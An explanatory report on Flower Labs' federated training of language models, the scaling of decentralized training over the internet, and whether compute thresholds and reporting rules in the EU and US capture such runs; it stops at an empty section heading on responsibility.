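# Flower Labs' distributed training and the debate over compute governance

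## How does Flower Labs train one model across separate sites, and what has it shown?

Flower Labs, a University of Cambridge spinout with bases in London and Hamburg, makes open-source software that trains a single AI model on computers in several places. According to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the company was founded in 2023, has raised over £23 million and has clients including the NHS and JP Morgan. Kahn (2024), in *AI startup Flower Labs, whose software allows AI models to be trained*, reported a $100 million valuation in February 2024. Much of the appeal is privacy, because a hospital can help train a model while its patient records stay on its own machines. Since 2024 Flower has also used the method to train large language models from scratch, which matters for how governments can oversee powerful AI.

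Many proposals for such oversight target compute, the computing work that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The debate concerns four policy tools. A compute threshold imposes legal duties once a model's training passes a set amount, such as 10^25 FLOP. Reporting rules require developers, and sometimes the cloud companies that rent out chips, to tell a government about large training runs. Data-center monitoring means watching the buildings, their power draw or their workloads for signs of such a run. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to particular countries. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains that regulating single large data centers has been attractive because governments can detect them easily and only a few organizations own one. Flower's method makes training a large model less dependent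 on such a data center.

Training compute has a simple approximate formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software works out how to correct the model. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) uses the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model would then need 140 billion tokens and about 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP. The formula doesn't depend on location, so a run over ten sites counts the same as a run in one building, provided someone adds up the operations performed at each site.

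Kryś and colleagues warn that other writers use "distributed training" and "decentralized training" interchangeably. They reserve the first term for a run across physically distant pools of compute with a central entity in charge, and the second for a run on compute that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Flower calls its own work decentralized even though a central server runs it, and Kryś and colleagues include Flower among the decentralized startups when they add up the sector's funding. Flower's usual term, "federated training", adds the requirement that each participant keep its data at its own site.

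### Why training usually stays in one building

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different slices of the data. At every step, each group computes a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that shows which way to adjust it. The groups then average their gradients before the next step begins, which requires sending a lot of data between them. Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024), in *Photon*, put typical links inside a data center at 100 to 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) and links between regions at 0.8 to 40 Gbps.

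Take a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. One copy is 14 gigabytes, which is 112 gigabits, and needs 112 seconds to cross a 1 Gbps link. Assume that one training step takes 5 seconds. If the sites exchange after every step, the chips compute for 5 seconds and wait for 112, so they sit idle 96% of the time. If the sites exchange every 500 steps, the chips compute for 2,500 seconds and wait for the same 112, about 4% of the time. (That counts a single transfer. A site that uploads its copy and then downloads the merged one waits twice as long, and the idle share goes to about 8%.)

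So the network stops being the obstacle if the model still learns well when the sites go 500 steps without an exchange.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, the basic method behind Flower's work, repeats the same round until training ends. The symbol θ stands for the full list of the model's parameters.

1. A coordinating server sends the current model, θ, to each of K sites.
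2. Each site k runs H ordinary training steps on its own data and ends up with its own version, θ_k.
3. Subtraction gives that site's update, Δ_k = θ − θ_k.
4. The server averages the K updates into one, Δ.
5. The server applies it: θ_new = θ − ηΔ, where η sets the size of the move.

When η = 1, the new model is the average of the site models. Photon, Flower's system for training language models, uses this setting by default, with H = 500 for its billion-parameter runs.

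Each site trains for hundreds of steps without the other sites' updates, whereas in ordinary training every step starts from a fully up-to-date model. The site models therefore drift apart, and averaging them loses some of the work each has done. Every site must also have enough memory to train the whole model, so a Photon site needs at least one powerful accelerator, and several for the larger models.

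DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, changes the last step. It treats the averaged update as a gradient in its own right and passes it to a second, "outer" optimizer with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds:

$$m_t = \mu m_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta(\Delta_t + \mu m_t)$$

With μ at 0.9, a direction on which the sites agree round after round builds up speed, and movements that keep reversing largely cancel.

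Photon went back to plain averaging and paired small batches at each site with high learning rates. Sani and colleagues found that this method reached a target perplexity in about half the time DiLoCo needed. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. The result comes from a narrow set of conditions. They used a 125-million-parameter model and set DiLoCo's η to 0.1, because higher values sped up early training but then kept the model from reaching the target. DiLoCo's developers had used much larger batches.

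### What Flower has trained

| Run | Sites and chips | Links | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowerLLM 1.3B (March 2024) | 4 sites, 16 A100s | 100 Mbps | 5.7 billion | 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 7B (October 2024) | 4 sites, 32 H100s | 0.8 Gbps at the slowest | 18 to 92 billion, inferred | 0.8 to 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, inferred |
| 13B (2025, in progress when described) | 4 clients | about 3 Gbps | no total given | unknown |
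| Collective-1 (announced March 2025) | not given | not given | not given | unknown |

Lane, Sani and Iacob, in *Introducing FlowerLLM*, presented the 1.3B model as more than three times the size of DeepMind's previous record for this kind of training. In a talk, *The Future of Large Language Models (and AI) is Federated*, Flower's co-founder and chief scientist Nicholas Lane (2024) listed the hardware as spread over four physical locations, with 100-megabit client links, which is ordinary broadband. The model was trained on 5.7 billion tokens, or about four per parameter, while the rule of thumb is 20. The training run therefore showed little more than that the method runs at that size. By that September, Flower had followed it with a 3B model trained on newer H100 chips.

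The 7B run is the best documented. Its four sites, in Utah, Texas, Quebec and the Indian state of Maharashtra, had eight H100s each, and a server in England coordinated them. Sani and colleagues report 95.5 hours of computing at 0.032 steps per second, which makes 11,000 steps per site, or 22 rounds of 500. If each site processed the listed batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at every step, the four sites together processed 92 billion tokens and used 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is inconsistent with the chip utilization they report, 7.1% of an H100's peak after a published correction, which implies only about 0.8 × 10^21 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more than 2,500 times higher than either estimate.

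The model scored 26.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing gets 25%. It did better on some easier tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 52.4%. Sani and colleagues fairly point out that they had not chosen the training text with such tests in mind, but the model is still too weak to deploy.

All the billion-parameter runs in the paper used C4, a public collection of web text, which the researchers shuffled and split into equal random shards. They tested the harder case, in which participants hold different kinds of text, only at 125 million parameters. That model still converged, but adding sites sped up training less than it did with uniform data. At the same size, training still worked but took more rounds when one or four of eight clients dropped out in every round, and it failed when seven did. Flower has therefore shown large-model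 training over slow links and small-model training on mixed data, but these results don't include the combination it advertises, a large model trained on many institutions' private data.

Sani, Iacob and Lane (2025) describe the 13B model in a blog post, *Photon*. It was trained across four clients on links of about 3 Gbps, with more than twice the throughput of ordinary training over the same connections. They had changed the training method so that clients also exchange the internal state of their optimizers, which makes each exchange larger (about three times as large with AdamW, the optimizer used in the earlier runs). The post reports that the model reached a lower perplexity with Photon than when trained centrally, but its only curve covers the first 16 rounds, with training still under way. A full run at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

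The evidence on Collective-1 is even more limited, since its announcement includes no model size or results. Vana, a network through which people pool and sell access to their personal data, announced the model jointly with Flower as the first "user-owned" foundation model. The plan was for millions of people to contribute data such as messages, health readings and car telemetry without giving up control of it.

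### Did Photon beat a data center?

Flower's boldest claim is that Photon outperformed centralized training. Photon's 7B model reached a given perplexity in 95.6 hours, about 35% less time than the 147.9 hours the centralized baseline took.

The paper divides those hours into computing and communication. Photon spent 95.5 of its 95.6 hours computing and 0.1 communicating, while the baseline spent 50.7 hours computing and 97.2 communicating. On matched hardware, Photon needed 1.9 times as much computing to reach the same point, but it finished sooner because the baseline spent so long on communication.

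Nobody clocked those 97.2 hours, either. Sani and colleagues calculated them from a formula for passing data around a ring of K sites:

$$T = \frac{2S(K-1)}{KB}$$

S is the size of the model and B is the speed of the slowest link, assumed to be 10 Gbps. For four sites and a model of about 13.3 gigabytes, one exchange takes 16 seconds. The baseline makes an exchange after each of its roughly 21,900 steps, which takes 97 hours in total, while Photon's 22 exchanges take six minutes.

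The result therefore depends on B, the link speed. By the same formula, the two methods take equal time at about 22 Gbps. At 100 Gbps, the bottom of the range the same paper gives for data-center links, the baseline finishes in about 60 hours and Photon still needs 95.5. The formula also overstates the baseline's time because it adds computing time and network time together, whereas standard training software sends gradients while the chips are still computing. Photon beat ordinary training run over connections too slow for that method. Sani and colleagues more or less concede this, noting that faster links such as InfiniBand would bring the total close to the computing time alone.

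A second claim is that Photon's 7B model ended up better than the centrally trained one, with a perplexity of 13.8 against 16.6 for "the same computational resources". This is hard to reconcile with Photon needing nearly twice the computing to reach the same perplexity. The most likely explanation is the batch sizes. The paper lists a batch of 1,024 sequences both for each Photon site and for the whole centralized run, and a Photon step takes almost four times as long. If each of the four sites processes a full batch per step, Photon has seen four times as much text after the same number of steps and should be ahead.

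Photon is still important for compute governance because four sites in North America and India can train a 7B model with almost no waiting for data exchanges. A round of 500 steps lasted about 4.3 hours. By the same formula, an exchange over the slowest real link in the federation, 0.8 Gbps between Maharashtra and Quebec, would take about 200 seconds, or 1.3% of the time. Training at four sites takes roughly double the chip time, electricity and FLOP, and this overhead tends to grow as sites are added.

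### Plans, deliveries and Endeavor

Flower says it wants to reach private data that never gets onto the public web and to pool chips that now sit apart or idle. Lane compared the computing power of 22,000 H100s with that of 20 million phone chips and predicted that every leading AI model would soon come from federated training. Training on phones remains a distant prospect as long as every Photon site has to hold the full model.

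The schedule has slipped as well. In March 2024 Lane and colleagues expected to reach at least 30 billion parameters within the year, and a 30B model was still on Lane's roadmap in September. By May 2025 the 13B run was the largest that Flower had described in any detail, and Sani and colleagues treated 100 billion parameters as an open question. In September 2026 the company's own list of papers, *Leading Decentralized LLM Research*, had no title announcing a federated run at 30 or 100 billion parameters.

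Flower released two models in 2026. The first, in April, was Lizzy, a 7-billion-parameter model for British users. Flower Labs' *Lizzy-7B* (2026) reports an MMLU score of 67.9, far above that of the Photon model of the same size. The company thanks the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo team and the American developer Arcee for foundations it built on. It also credits its own years of research on distributed systems, but does not say that it trained Lizzy across sites.

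On 1 September 2026, Tech.eu reported that Flower Labs, a Cambridge spinout, had launched Endeavor 1.0, a model "competitive" with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Endeavor scored 92.0 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where Flower lists 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This result alone does not show that training across separate sites has caught up with the frontier, though readers who know Flower for federated training could easily take it that way.

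Flower Labs did not train Endeavor from scratch. In its launch announcement, Flower Labs (2026) explains that Endeavor builds on leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that it "deliberately" avoids recreating what they already do well. Flower then added continual pre-training (further training on new text), post-training and some merging of models. The company does not give a parameter count, name the base model or mention training across sites in the announcement, the datasheet (Flower Labs' *Endeavor 1.0*, 2026) or the later documentation (Flower Labs' *Endeavor*). Some of the later stages may have run across sites, but even then, much of the ability would have come from the base model, which other developers trained.

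### A coordinator and a guest list

Photon's design assumes participants who know one another. Sani and colleagues describe several independent institutions, each with its own chips and data. A server hosted by one of the institutions or a trusted third party picks the sites for each round, sends out the model and collects the results. In the Photon paper, however, Flower Labs paid for all the computing, so the 7B run counts as distributed training in the sense that Kryś, Sharma and Egan propose, whatever Flower calls it. A consortium of hospitals using the same software would be an intermediate case, with many owners and one coordinator.

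In the networks that Kryś and colleagues worry about most, anyone can join without approval, cryptographic proofs verify each contributor's work, and the machines coordinate directly, so there is no central server to switch off. As of 2025 no training system had all of these features, though several startups aimed to build one that did. With Photon, a regulator could still ask one organization for the list of sites, the chips at each and the number of steps they ran.

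## How large could training over the internet become?

Flower's best-documented run used at most 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 used more than 100,000 times as much, about 5 × 10^26, and is the largest known training run according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Other projects have narrowed the gap to about 1,000-fold. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla thinks that training a frontier model over the internet is technically feasible, but that the projects trying it probably won't get enough chips this decade.

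### Squeezing a model through a home connection

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Suppose that people used such connections to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, by the ordinary method, with an exchange at every step. Each parameter's entry in the gradient takes 32 bits and has to travel up and then back down:

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^6 \text{ bits per second}} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

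By Epoch AI's count the training takes about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last 5,000 years.

Low-communication training removes most of this delay. If the nodes exchange updates every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, 5,000 years becomes ten. Rounding each entry from 32 bits to 4 (quantization) reduces that to 15 months. Sending only the largest quarter of the entries (sparsification) reduces it to under four months, roughly the length of a big training run anyway. Streaming DiLoCo can then hide much of the remaining delay by having the nodes send one piece of the model while they continue training. These figures are only illustrative, since each technique reduces quality somewhat and nobody has tried all of them together on a model of that size.

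Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a real run that compressed its updates much harder. Their method, SparseLoCo, cuts the update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends only the 64 largest from each. An entry costs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so 896 bits replace the 131,072 in the full block, a 146-fold saving. Throwing away 98% of every update would normally do a lot of damage. To limit it, each node keeps a running store, e, of whatever it didn't send:

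$$\hat{\Delta} = Q(\text{Top-}k(\beta e + \Delta)), \qquad e_{\text{new}} = \beta e + \Delta - \hat{\Delta}$$

Here Δ is the node's update, Top-k selects the largest entries, Q rounds them, and β, set at 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. Small changes that keep going in the same direction add up in the store until they are large enough to send.

All of these methods still require every node to hold the full model, which rules out home computers for training large models. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each node only a few of the model's layers. Data passes through the nodes in order, and most of the traffic is activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. This suits large models better than small ones, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation.

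In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 nodes contributed, most of them consumer graphics cards, and training continued as nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. With activations compressed about 100-fold, the run reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralized run on H100s.

Epoch AI's estimate of how large training over the internet could become starts from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet with 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That run exchanged updates every 100 steps and rounded them to 8 bits, but did little else to save bandwidth. Rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the entries in each update would allow a model eight times larger on the same links. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so compute rises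 with the square of model size, and an eightfold larger model would use 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with computing would allow a further doubling in model size, which would increase compute by another factor of four.

Multiplied together, these gains give about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would cross a 10^25 threshold, but it is about 30 times less than Grok 4 used. The claim that frontier scale is feasible therefore depends on further techniques, such as splitting the model or compressing as heavily as Covenant did. Both have now worked at smaller scales, so the claim looks reasonable.

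### The price of more nodes

Drift between the nodes' models costs more as nodes are added. By Epoch AI's reading of DeepMind's tests, going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for n nodes is

$$1.5^{\log_8 n} \approx n^{0.195}$$

For 10,000 nodes, the formula gives a penalty factor of 6, so the network would do the useful work of about 1,700 nodes. The formula extrapolates from a result at eight nodes to a network 1,250 times larger, so the real penalty could easily be quite different.

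Small networks have done both worse and better than the formula predicts. The formula gives 1.3 for four nodes, but Photon, with four sites, needed 1.9 times the computing of its centralized baseline. A newer DeepMind method does much better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight "learners", each a separate group of chips. The model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Results were similarly close at 9 billion parameters. Test averages could hide a modest penalty, but a loss of a third of the compute would probably show up in the results.

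Their method also avoids waiting for the slowest node. Each learner sends pieces of its model to a central server, which merges whatever has arrived after a short grace period and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A broken learner drops out of the merge and catches up later. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight learners, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

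The actual experiments used on the order of a thousand chips on Google's own network, so they are weak evidence about training over home broadband. They are better evidence about using idle chips. When spare learners quadrupled the available computing power for part of a run, training time fell by 38%, compared with 20% for the ordinary method.

### Reinforcement learning travels better

After pre-training, developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software updates the model to make the better ones more likely. Writing the attempts takes most of the chip time and doesn't require nodes to exchange gradients. Each node downloads the model, writes attempts, and sends back the text, which is far smaller than a gradient. The node's copy of the model can also be two to five updates out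 of date, so the node can keep writing while it downloads a newer version.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest case that Epoch AI found. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems to train QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The system discarded any group of attempts that all received the same score, because the model learns nothing from comparing them. The nodes therefore had to generate more attempts for each update, and they ended up using four times as much compute as the nodes that trained the model.

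INTELLECT-2 started from a finished model built by another developer, so pre-training, the hard part, was already done. Prime Intellect returned to a centralized cluster to train its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

### The record so far

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | up to 14 nodes, 112 H100s |
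| Consilience (2025, unfinished when tested) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | not given |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | about 17 nodes at a time, each with at least 8 B200s |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 single A100s |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 nodes, mostly consumer cards |

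Parameter counts are a poor guide to the size of these runs. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents the startup Macrocosmos's model as the largest yet trained over the open internet, but the company stopped the run after two days because of the cost. Orion-100B used less compute than Flower's 7B model. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would have taken seven years. The run did show that 16 single chips in separate places can together hold and train a model of that size, at about 65% of data-center speed.

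Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run by compute. Anyone with the hardware could join it through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own token. Strangers may send junk or copy each other's work, so a validator program tested a sample of the updates each round. The program checked whether each sampled update improved the model, and whether the update helped more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text. A contributor who had not trained on the assigned text would tend to fail the second check.

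Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the data and training recipes differ too much for a controlled comparison. They also finished training on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, which may have raised the MMLU score. Still, Covenant-72B is a usable model, unlike Photon's. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, judged that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

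Training over the internet is also different from training on home computers. A Covenant node needed at least eight B200s, which Cruz prices at about $50 an hour. The nodes' connections may also have been faster than reported. Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, with each node's downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But a compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and each node had to download updates from up to 19 others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The numbers fit much better if the limit was 500 mega*bytes* per second, or 4 Gbps, which is ordinary for a commercial server but well beyond most homes.

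### Where would the chips come from?

In theory, there are plenty of chips for training over the internet. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in the world at the end of 2025, with less than 2% of them in any one data center, and many chips sit idle for long periods. Getting their owners to contribute is harder. Covenant-72B's training used about 135 B200s on average, if each node contributed the minimum of eight, and Lidin and colleagues had to extend their training schedule because they had fewer contributors than they needed.

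Epoch AI put the throughput of Covenant's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. That estimate is probably too high, because at that rate the whole run would have taken six days, while the batch sizes and round times in the Covenant paper imply about 80 days. Average throughput would then be closer to 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, over 4,000 times less than a frontier data center.

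The case for catching up rests on growth. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute in the largest decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has grown fivefold. The gap would then close by a factor of four each year:

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln (20/5)} \approx 5.0 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, and rounding may explain the difference. The result also depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI derives its rate of 20-fold a year from a total increase of 600,000-fold since 2020, but over a full five years that increase works out to only 14-fold a year. At that rate, catching up would take more than six and a half years.

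Even the five-year version has a problem, which is the size of the run at which the two lines meet. After five years of such growth, both would stand at about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to judge what is attainable, and neither comes anywhere near this:

- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Held for 100 days, that would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
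- **Bitcoin's** mining network represents about $30 billion of equipment. Its specialized machines can't train AI models, but the same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The Folding@home comparison is generous because it requires the network to sustain its record performance for over three months. The Bitcoin comparison depends on payment, because miners bought their equipment to earn money. At 20-fold annual growth, decentralized training would reach Folding@home's scale in little more than a year and Bitcoin's in about three years. If Bitcoin's scale is the ceiling, frontier training would be about 18 times larger than decentralized training when it reached that limit.

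Epoch AI says instead that the growth could last three to six years. That range fits growth of fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap closes, but not 20-fold growth. It would make sense if the pool of compute available to such networks also grew fivefold a year. That is possible, but it is a much stronger assumption than assuming a network as big as Bitcoin's.

Growth in the first year of the forecast fell well short of the trend. Twenty-fold growth from the end of 2025 would have put the record at about 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is less than twice the size of Consilience, and nothing larger seems to have followed it.

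BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the founder of Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor in April 2026 and sold about $10 million of its token, whose price fell by at least a fifth. Other contributors restarted the network from its open-source code and scheduled a larger run, with a trillion parameters, for May. That run does not appear to have produced a finished model. The restart shows that such a network can continue after its founders leave, but contributors who work for tokens may leave when the price drops.

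Open projects also have easier ways to get compute. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on compute donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for any one token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the compute of the largest run that a paid network of strangers has completed.

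Ege Erdil, then a colleague of Sevilla's, was more skeptical. In March 2025, he thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on ordinary computers. His view still looks right for the machines people have at home, since Pluralis-8B used about 20,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has suggested that this kind of training could be a "fast-follower" approach, behind the frontier but not hopelessly so. Covenant-72B fits the description of a follower, but it roughly matched Llama 2 about 32 months after Meta released that model, so calling the approach fast is still a stretch.

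The lag could shrink if the compute needed to train leading models stops growing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP, or about 200 times Covenant's total.

### When one company links its own data centers

A company that owns several large data centers faces few of these limits. It can lay its own fiber between them, and it has already paid for the chips. Epoch AI calls this decentralized training too, but it counts as distributed training because one company is in charge.

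Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example that uses 10 gigawatts, more than any single power plant in the United States can supply. It places data centers beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 km of fiber. In 100 days, this system could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

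The sites would exchange gradients at every step, which avoids the quality penalty that DiLoCo brings. To finish on time, each step must take about 4.8 seconds, and the designers allow another quarter of a second for the exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cross the network. Sending the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model in the remaining time would require 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings without chips. In the worst case, the exchanges would add five days to the run.

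Some forms of multi-site training already work. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-center buildings. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 km apart at over 96% of single-site speed, though it used only 3,072 chips in total.

Companies still prefer one big campus because linked sites need more permits and more engineering and have more points of failure. Epoch AI expects developers to split a training run across sites only when they can't get enough power in one place, probably at scales above 10 gigawatts. So far they have been able to get enough. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

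## Do compute thresholds and reporting rules still catch models trained this way?

No run on contributed machines has come close to the thresholds that lawmakers set for the most advanced models. Covenant-72B, the largest to finish, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, while the main thresholds are 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California. Whether the thresholds would work on a bigger run depends on three issues that people in the debate tend to conflate: whether splitting the work changes the total compute, whether anyone knows that total, and whether anyone legally counts as the responsible developer.

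### What the laws count

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | about 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California's SB 53, frontier developer | 10^26 operations | transparency report for each new frontier model |
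| SB 53, large frontier developer | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | also a published safety framework |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations for a model, or 10^20 per second for a single cluster | reports to the federal government |

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models and carry "systemic risk". The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to issue fines since August 2026. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk.

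Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free licence, publish its parameters and charge nothing for it are exempt from most documentation duties. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and they lose the exemption if the model carries systemic risk. On compute alone, Covenant-72B and Consilience pass the 10^23 FLOP threshold, while INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Flower's documented federated runs fall below it.

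California's SB 53 applies to any "person" who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The law also has a revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue. A developer that meets only the compute test only has to provide a high-level transparency report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

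President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came first, in October 2023. President Trump revoked it when he took office, but it is still relevant because its reporting rules covered computing clusters as well as models.

### Ten small runs still add up to one big one

The Commission lets developers estimate compute from their hardware. For a run over several sites, the calculation is a sum:

$$C = \sum_k N_k L_k H_k U_k$$

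Site k runs N chips for L seconds, each with peak speed H and average utilization U. Under the guidelines, when a developer makes a model by averaging several sets of weights, the compute used to produce all of them counts. A consortium therefore can't present a federated run as many small models that happened to be merged.

If anything, a compute threshold is more likely to catch a distributed run, because distributed training uses more compute. A centralized run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP stays under the EU threshold, but a federated run with Photon's 1.9-fold overhead would need 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same quality, which is over the threshold.

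Training compute can be hard to estimate accurately. The Commission accepts estimates based either on hardware or on model size and the amount of training text, provided they are accurate to within 30%. The two methods give results that differ fivefold when applied to Flower's published figures for Photon's 7B model. The difference doesn't matter for a model this small, but it would for one near a compute threshold.

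The rules also leave a gap for reinforcement learning. Compute spent generating synthetic training data counts toward the threshold, even if the developer discards the data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Most of INTELLECT-2's compute went to generating the model's attempts at problems. Read literally, the exception would let an open project exclude that compute by publishing the attempts.

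A rule about clusters is much easier to slip past. In Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned pointed out that Executive Order 14110's cluster rule applied to single data centers, with internal links above 100 Gbps and a peak of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s. Two sites with 60,000 each would have exceeded it together, and neither would have had to report. (The order's separate rule for models above 10^26 had no such gap.)

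Splitting training across sites doesn't always avoid the reporting rule. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, each of the 23 sites would average about 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second, enough that all of them would have had to be reported. Better drafting can also close the gap. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same speed thresholds but dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center.

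### Who knows the total?

In the EU, developers must estimate their own total training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. California also relies on company disclosure, but SB 53 empowers government bodies to check what companies claim about risk, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, partly to see whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them.

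Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, suggests using their billing records to verify what developers report. Splitting a run across providers weakens this check. If a developer divided 10^26 FLOP equally among 20 providers, each would see only 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold, and wouldn't know about the other 19.

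A regulator can ask the coordinator of a Flower-style consortium how much compute a training run used. An open network may have no coordinator, but its total compute can be easier to find. For example, Covenant-72B's parameter and token counts are public, so anyone can estimate its training compute with the 6ND formula (6 × parameters × tokens).

Outsiders have typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to its chief science officer, even though Anthropic is a single company with a known address. An open network's training compute, by contrast, can be estimated in advance, because the network has to settle on a model size and an amount of text before it starts, even if it can't predict how many contributors will join.

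The troublesome case is a group that secretly rents chips in many places. It would probably prefer a private coordinator to an open network, because recruiting strangers would make the training harder to keep secret.

### Who is responsible when many parties contribute?

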